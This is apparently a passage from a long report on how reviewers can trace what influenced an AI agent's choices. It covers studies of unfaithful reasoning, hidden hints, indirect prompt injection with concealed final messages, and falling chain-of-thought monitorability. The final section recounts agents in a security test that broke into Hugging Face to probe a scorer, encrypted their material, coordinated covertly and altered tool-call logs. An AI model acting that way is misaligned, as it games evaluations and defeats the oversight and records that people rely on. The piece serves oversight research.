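The forum post reached the login agent as tool output, with an address and an outside author, so the agent could truthfully report that a post had recommended K. A planted sentence has no visible outside source and is written in the first person.

In a small case study by Hao and colleagues, the reason DeepSeek-R1 gave for its answer depended on where an instruction appeared. They asked the model for the five most important American presidents and put the same text telling it to omit Lincoln in three different places. When the text was in the user's message, the model replied that the user had asked for the omission. When it was in the system prompt, the model attributed the rule in its reasoning to "the assistant's think section" but gave historical criteria in its reply. When it was in the reasoning, the model treated the omission as its own decision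 and again gave historical criteria. The system prompt also stated that users could not see the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged the model to leave out the real reason.

The case study didn't include a web page, so its disclosure rates can't be applied directly to the forum post. They probably apply better after the agent has read the post and written "K looks like the standard choice", because the stranger's claim is then a sentence in the agent's own reasoning. The saved note falls between these two cases because it arrives through a tool but is in the agent's own words.

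An explanation can also be wrong because the harness has removed the model's earlier reasoning. The model may then have no record of why it made a decision, and can only guess from the same history the reviewer sees. Anyone who asks for an explanation should log the exact context the model was given with the question.

### Hints in the prompt

Studies of hints are closer to the forum post, because the influence comes from text that the model reads. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with added hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a professor's opinion, an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer, and information presented as leaked. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest for appeals to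 consistency, at 35.5%. The agent's reasoning in the login run may therefore be especially likely to leave out the saved note, which looks like the agent's own earlier conclusion.

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared models' reasoning with the answers a user would see. It covers 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

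| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answer mentioned the hint in about a third of these cases, and either the answer or the reasoning mentioned it in 88%. The gap varied widely between models, with the hint appearing only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models mentioned the professor in both places in 58.8% of cases, but they mentioned the earlier answer only in their reasoning in 72.2% of cases.

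A word search is a crude way to measure this, because listed words such as "source" and "pattern" can easily turn up by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. Some of the responses may also have been mistakes that the model would have made without a hint. Other methods have problems too. *Lie to Me* reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

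The reviewer of the login run faces the reverse question. Young's figures show how often a model mentions a hint that it followed, while the reviewer sees a mention and wants to know whether the agent followed the post. The value of the mention as evidence depends on a ratio:

R = P(mention | influence) / P(mention | no influence)

If the agent mentions the post when explaining its choice, the reviewer multiplies the odds that the post influenced the choice by R. R is how often agents mention a post that influenced them, divided by how often they mention one that didn't. To take invented numbers, if agents mention the post in 88% of the runs where it influenced them and 80% of the runs where it didn't, R is 1.1 and a mention is very weak evidence of influence. If the second figure is only 20%, R is 4.4 and a mention is much stronger evidence. The lower value of R seems more realistic, because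 an agent that has just opened a forum post will probably mention it whether or not it takes the advice.

An agent's silence about an input may be even weaker evidence than what it says. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An honest post about a good package is a helpful hint, so if agents behave the same way, a reviewer would learn almost nothing about the post's influence from reasoning that never mentions it.

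### Doubts that do not change the outcome

Suppose the login agent had written "forum posts can be unreliable" and then installed K. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewers good reason not to conclude from that remark that the agent had discounted the post.

In one study, researchers gave 14 models a web search tool and replaced the correct answers in its results with plausible false ones. The models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results. On a smaller set of questions, four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated the false answer about half the time.

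Where the models' reasoning was available, it sometimes explicitly doubted the search result or even contained the correct answer. The models still passed on the false answer and rarely warned the user that anything conflicted with it. A reviewer who finds such doubt has good reason to rerun the decision without the search result, but the doubt doesn't show that the result had no influence.

### Final messages after a prompt injection

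Attackers can try to make an agent take a harmful action and then not mention it in its final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to make 13 models take harmful actions by altering one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or a web page. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a judging model also scored the agent's final message, and one requirement was always that the message reveal neither the injection nor the harmful action.

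Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or roughly 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker, however, can try more than once.

The competition shows that an agent can carry out a stranger's instruction and then send a message with no sign of it. It doesn't show how often that happens when an injection works, because in the scenarios that required concealment, an attempt that changed the action but left a trace in the message counted as a failure, like one that changed nothing.

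Newer models vary even more. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests that Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The competition's rates are for single attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 7% of the time, so the best recent result, 2.3%, is probably an improvement.

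The post in the login run contains no command, and the agent's final message probably wouldn't mention it even if nothing had gone wrong. The absence of the word "forum" from that message therefore isn't evidence for or against the post having influenced the agent.

### Models that write less down

Much of the evidence above comes from open models whose reasoning anyone can read, but with the strongest models, written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes from tests on unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

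One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from 凤凰网科技, cites AISI's finding that without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Choosing a package for login sessions takes far less thought, so a current model could easily do it without writing out any reasoning.

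Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and called that good news for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that by the autumn, the success rate of instructions to alter the reasoning had risen from 1.7% with GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% with GPT-6 Astra.

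OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that some changes to model design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but calls the measures of both abilities imperfect. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. A model's ability to leave something out of its reasoning isn't evidence that it did so in a given run.

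### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model no longer writes down its reasoning, researchers can try to read it from the model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work, partly because investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on identifying which parts of the context drove a decision (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect internal activity.

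One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, converts the activity at an intermediate layer of the model into words for the concepts represented there. It relies on averages over many positions in a text, and some of them add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They present it as an early result.

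A readout taken when the login agent chose K might contain words such as "popular" or "forum" that appear nowhere in its reasoning. The reviewer would then know that the model was representing the idea, but would still need a removal test to learn whether the idea changed the choice. Most reviewers couldn't produce the readout, because it requires access to the model's internals, and only the provider of a closed model has that access.

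An input's influence is also harder to detect in some decisions than in others. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect when models had relied on a hint, testing models that reason in words and models that reason in internal states. Success depended less on the form of the reasoning than on access to the model's internals and on features of the task, such as whether the correct answer restricts the reasoning that could support it. The choice of a package restricts that reasoning very little, because a model can write a plausible case for almost any popular package.

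### Why the reasoning still belongs in the log

A log without the working reasoning would be considerably worse. In more than half of Young's cases, the hint appeared only in the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than reading its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from many laboratories, calls such monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile but still recommends investing in it alongside other methods.

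OpenAI still reads its models' reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes scan a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool calls, and other agents can examine the whole transcript. The decline in how informative models' reasoning is may also be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained models in a way that made their behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning. This also worked on models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training.

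A reviewer also needs the reasoning for removal tests, since it is part of the context for the agent's later steps.

The harness should store the reasoning exactly as the provider returns it and record whether it is the full text or a summary. In the graph of the run, any reason the agent gives for choosing K is a declared relation, the weakest kind. If the reasoning mentions the forum post, the reviewer can start by testing what happens when that post is removed. The post stays on the list of inputs to test even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

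## Showing the evidence to a reviewer

A log with trust marks and removal tests helps only if the reviewer notices what it contains about K. People are poor at this without help, and several research groups have recently tested screens meant to make it easier.

### What people notice on their own

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often people notice that someone has manipulated their agent into acting against them. They built HAT-Lab, a platform on which participants do realistic work with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. In each of nine scenarios, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document, its memory or a tool description. Each of the 303 participants completed three scenarios and then said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

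Among participants who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The paper's lower figure, 2.7%, counts only people who also described the attack correctly. In one scenario, a hidden instruction in a job advert made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. A participant who found the spelling odd would count towards the 8.6%, but would count towards the 2.7% only if they also worked out that something had manipulated the agent.

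Both figures are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues present them as percentages of participants and give an overall rate of 14.1% for noticing something. But they also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, so the percentages are probably averages over tasks. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, but on any reading, most participants noticed nothing.

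In one scenario, which closely resembles the login run, the participant asked the agent which software library to use for a new function. The researchers had planted a false developer guide in the agent's knowledge base, and the agent recommended a malicious package whose name imitated a real one. None of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. At most 69 professionals saw this scenario, and probably far fewer, since nobody saw all nine. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output without questioning how the agent had reached it. An experienced developer could easily review K's session code in the same way.

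Stronger warnings raised the detection rate somewhat. It was 20.0% among people who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% among those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output looked suspicious. The alerts helped most where checking was easy, raising the rate from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented citations but only from 7.9% to 15% for a comparison of travel prices. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system.

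Participants who were confident they could spot problems with AI were no better at noticing attacks. About three quarters were confident, and they noticed attacks in 8.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the rest.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who read an agent's code closely may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

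Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for access to the internet or connected tools. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have little to consult if a choice like K went wrong.

Knowing about the risks didn't make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear more about incidents and approve more. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four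 of the seven types of action carelessly, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve.

The respondents reported their own habits, and were recruited through social media and a paid research platform. The true rates could be higher, since few people like to admit to carelessness.

### Fifty prompts later

Approval also becomes a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe and should be approved.

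A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall during the session. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, so it had an interest in the result, but we would expect habituation to make people block fewer commands as a session goes on.

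Users seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its permission prompts. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a better one, not because they see a danger. But a plan shows a developer several choices while they are still easy to change, whereas a prompt to install K shows a single command in the middle of the work.

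### What reviewers miss in a standard log

A reviewer who opens the log of a run has more information than a single prompt provides. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such logs at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser. Its standard display lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, alongside screenshots.

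Participants first ran three tasks at once with this display. One of nine pizza orders came out wrong, as did five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve price calculations for an aquarium, even with a person supervising. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, although the browser showed only two.

Many of the aquarium errors came from choices the agent made without asking. In six runs it couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. A third participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point,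 but trusted the result anyway. A reviewer who finds a forum post in the login log might well notice the unofficial source and still trust the result.

Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after a break. The researchers therefore designed three shorter views and asked participants to judge finished tasks with each of them:

| View | What it shows | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time when the agent was wrong |
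|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The figures for wrong answers amount to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each view also had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

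The participants' explanations make the ranking more believable. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. A flowchart of the login run would show the agent reading the policy, researching packages, opening the documentation, installing K and running the tests. A careful developer would take roughly the same steps, and the flowchart would look the same whether K was a good package or a trap.

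The specification view lists what the agent assumed and what it failed to find. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family doesn't want guest passes. Participants praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. But several felt lost without the order of events. They went back to the full log eight times with this view, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

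### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements the agent had met had a green tick, those it hadn't settled had a yellow question mark, and those the evidence contradicted had a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this design and four with the standard display.

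Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Among participants who missed an error, however, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just statistically significant.

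The links probably saved time because they led people straight to the relevant passage, but they didn't show whether the passage was true. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that those ticks raised confidence. They point out that participants could use a browser and that many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar.

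Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the login run, the 24-hour limit is the easy item to check. If the screen also showed a green tick beside "well-maintained package", and the tick came from the agent's final message, the reviewer would be more confident in K for no good reason.

A better display can help a lot with other questions. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram with failed actions in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred and what had caused it. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the plain log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. But those questions are about what happened in a run. Installing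 K succeeded, so the diagram would not show any step in red.

Before designing VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. The users questioned the reliability of summaries written by the agent and preferred records of observable actions. The results with green ticks suggest that this preference was justified.

### Putting the consequence into one sentence

Some actions look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are fine, and only the file's history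 makes the action forbidden.

Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted recorder and not from the agent's description.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

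For the invoices, the screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It also shows the user's restriction but doesn't label this a violation. The reviewer has to compare these facts with the restriction.

To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

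| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The above, with the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Chronological log | The above, with the user's restriction and every earlier event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
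| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from log to ledger, only reorganises what is already in the log, so it should show the effect of organisation alone. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95% probability under the researchers' model, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger probably helps, but the interval includes no effect, and 20 people per interface are too few to be sure.

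Refusals of legitimate requests matter too, because a screen that made people refuse everything would score perfectly on unsafe ones. Volunteers refused 10 of 120 legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 17 of 120 with the ledger. Overall, they decided correctly 80.8% of the time with the ledger and 68.3% with the conventional prompt, but that comparison depends on half of the requests being unsafe. If nearly all requests were legitimate, as in ordinary work, volunteers would make fewer wrong decisions with the conventional prompt, although wrongly approving an unsafe request might do far more harm than refusing a legitimate one.

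The ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed when data passes through several files, and that reviewers may need to see each step. The recommendation of K is a similar case, because it reached the login run partly through a saved note.

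### The monitor behind the screen

The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequence. In practice, software has to produce those statements, and the reviewer isn't shown any violation that the software misses.

The ledger relies on a monitor that records tool calls and tracks which files came from which, so each new file gets the history of everything that went into it. For each proposed action, the monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In a test on 120 violations, it identified 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It identified 86% of the violations that were recognisable only from earlier steps, compared with 95% of the rest. When parts of the record were missing, it identified only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

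Those rates are less reassuring when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are violations and the monitor performs as it did in the test. It would flag about 9 of the 10, along with 41 of the 990 harmless actions (990 × 5/120). A reviewer would see about 50 alerts, more than 80% of them false. After a week of that, many people would dismiss the real ones without checking them too. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, but they couldn't measure it because half the requests in their study were unsafe.

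The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked everything it classed as a violation or couldn't classify, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. It also completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues propose leaving the clear cases to the software and sending people the unknown ones, with a statement of what evidence is missing, which seems a sensible use of people's limited attention. They also want a study in which some of the statements are deliberately wrong, because a confidently worded statement could lead reviewers to stop checking.

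### Running the command before approving it

The text of a coding agent's command may show a reviewer very little about what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a project. In one project, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, where someone has altered the build instructions, it deletes the source code.

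The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then writes a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive data. A separate model compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. With Caper, 7.8% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, whereas the same approving model blocked 61.8% without the report. The report apparently let the model tell when a command was dangerous.

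No people took part in the tests, but a typical report is under one kilobyte, so a person could read it. It would be much more useful in a prompt about K than the bare install command, because the reviewer would see which files the installation wrote and whether it tried to read passwords. A package that behaves well on installation and misbehaves a month later would pass. The report also covers only what the command did, so it wouldn't show that a stranger suggested installing K.

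### Decisions that nobody is asked about

The choice of K may never appear on an approval screen. If the developer has allowed the agent to install packages, no prompt appears, and the ledger's monitor would return "allowed" because no rule in the project forbids K. If a prompt does appear, the reviewer decides whether a command may run, but the agent has already chosen K over package L and the framework's built-in sessions.

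Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, try to put such choices to the developer before the agent writes any code. Aporia is an extension for a widely used code editor. The developer types a goal, and an agent asks yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into a list called the Decision Bank, which the developer can edit or add to at any point. For each decision, a second agent writes tests that the finished code should pass, and a third agent then writes the code.

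In the paper's example, a programmer wants to control who can see what in a system for reviewing conference papers. Aporia asks whether to hide the reviewers' names from the authors. The question reminds the programmer that authors' names should be hidden from reviewers too, and this decision also goes into the Decision Bank. An ordinary agent might have made the choice in one line of a long plan, and the programmer would probably have accepted the plan without noticing the decision.

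In the user study, 14 programmers each did two 25-minute tasks, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code, both running the same model. Afterwards they had to describe the rules their code enforced without looking at the code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code with Aporia, and 12.1% with Claude Code. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could still open the papers' PDF files.

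The 14 programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, mostly because its questions prompted them to. Nine mentioned that Aporia had raised points they hadn't thought of. With Claude Code, seven began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it for the survey.

The tests were less successful. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests, and several found them too long to read closely. Programmers used the Decision Bank instead, because they could take it in at a glance. Questions can also become another kind of approval prompt. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and Kasibatla and colleagues observed that some others tended to answer yes without much thought.

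For the login task, Aporia might show the developer the question "Should sessions use package K?" The developer would then at least know there was a choice. But the tests would pass with either K or L, so they couldn't show whether K was better. And if the agent that wrote the question had read the forum post, its argument for answering yes might simply repeat the post. Aporia links its arguments to code but doesn't mark who wrote the outside text behind them, and a reviewer needs that information next to the decision.

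### Three views of the login change

Suppose a colleague reviews the login change the next morning. A plain code change might look like this, with invented names:

```
packages.txt
+ package-k 4.2

login.py
+ import package_k
+ sessions = package_k.Sessions(max_age_hours=24)
```

The colleague can compare the 24 hours with the project policy, if they remember that there is one. They can look for mistakes in the code. They can also see that K is new, but they can't see that the agent had alternatives or where it got the idea.

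With a chronological log, the colleague has much more to work with:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Received request: "Add login sessions" |
| 2 | Read the project policy |
| 3 | Opened saved note on sessions |
| 4 | Searched the web and opened a forum post |
| 5 | Opened the documentation for package K |
| 6 | Installed package K, version 4.2 |
| 7 | Wrote session code with a 24-hour limit |
| 8 | Ran the tests, all passed |

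Everything in this table is true, and it would reassure most people because it shows that the agent consulted the policy before it started and the official documentation before it installed anything. To see the problem, the colleague has to open the note from step 3, trace it to an earlier run, recognise that it summarises the post in step 4, and then notice that the documentation doesn't compare K with anything. In a real log, those clues would be scattered among hundreds of other lines.

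A view organised by decision puts them together. The rerun figures are the invented ones from the removal test.

| | Session limit | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 24 hours | K, version 4.2 |
| Rule that applies | Project policy: "Sessions may last 24 hours at most" | None; the request left the choice open |
| Text in favour | Project policy (security lead) | **Untrusted:** forum post (anyone)<br>**Untrusted:** saved note, a summary of the same post |
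| Other text the agent read | **Untrusted:** forum post (anyone), recommends 30 days | **Untrusted:** documentation (K's maintainers), explains how to use K |
| Reruns without the untrusted recommendation | Not done | K chosen in 20% of reruns, against 90% with the post and note |
| Missing evidence | What the agent would choose without the policy | Any comparison with package L or the built-in sessions |

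The screen could state the main point above the table, in the ledger's style: "The agent read one recommendation of K, in a public forum post. The saved note repeats it." The colleague can then see that the session limit follows a rule and that the choice of package is based on a stranger's recommendation. They might ask for a comparison with L, look up K's security history, or decide that a small internal website doesn't justify further checks.

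Each source is listed with who could have written it, such as "anyone" or "K's maintainers", because these call for different amounts of suspicion. Nearly every package choice draws on outside text, including official manuals, so a reviewer who sees the same "untrusted" warning on all of them will soon stop reading it.

The table also has no ticks. The harness can fill in some cells from its records, such as the version of K and the origin of the note. Other cells depend on judgement, such as which texts count in favour of a decision and which rule applies to it. The study of source labels found that even trained annotators often disagree on such questions. Those cells should link to the original text and name the person or model that filled them in. If the login agent filled them in itself, the colleague would only be getting the account in its final message again, in a tidier format.

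None of these studies tested a screen like this on a choice of package, so its benefit is a guess. The consent ledger results suggest that most of the benefit would come from showing facts missing from the code change, such as the origin of the note, and that the layout might add a smaller benefit. The Microsoft Research results are a reason to measure reviewers' confidence as well as their accuracy.

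Somebody also has to choose which decisions get a column. The login agent made others, such as where to store the sessions and what a visitor sees when one expires, and a table with thirty columns would be no easier to read than the log. Kasibatla and colleagues face the same problem with Aporia, which may omit the most important question. It is reasonable to start with choices that bring in outside code or involve a written rule, since a mistake there could affect every visitor who logs in.

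## Reviewing logs too long for a person to read

The chronological log of the login run has eight lines, so a colleague can read all of it. When agents work for days or in large groups, their logs are too long for anyone to read in full.

The best-documented example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During an internal security test at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find information that would help them pass the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. A person reading one action a minute would need 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days, to review them all. The agents averaged nearly three actions a minute, so a person reading at that pace during the intrusion would have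 kept falling further behind.

### What the investigators had

Hugging Face staff put the actions in order by matching a set of the agents' own logs against the platform's logs. They had retrieved the agents' logs from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion. The agents had encrypted some of the material, and a language model helped decipher most of it. The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

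These records showed what happened, but not who was responsible. Hugging Face still did not know which model had driven the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found some of the same credentials and the same outside account in both investigations.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, even though responders had already found the evidence in the records.

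The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, that included the agents' reasoning. They also received a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

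The agents' reasoning led METR to a different explanation of the attack from Hugging Face's. Hugging Face, working mainly from actions, believed that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already ruled out a legitimate solution to their tasks. Hugging Face's account also describes a single agent, while METR counted about 700 that took part.

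### What the transcripts lacked

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those. Its analysts looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, then assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the test mostly covered stretches where known times were close together. An error of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of a message and an action, and reviewers need the correct order to tell whether the message could have influenced the action.

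Many transcripts also had gaps. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had altered the record of a tool call. In one, the recorded output of a command that should have printed "REAL" is "SPOOFTEST". Every alteration METR found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. A separate ledger of the model's traffic, like the one Dai and colleagues built, would help settle the question.

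### Influence among 1,200 agents

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the message board. Messages from other agents were untrusted input, and METR notes that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

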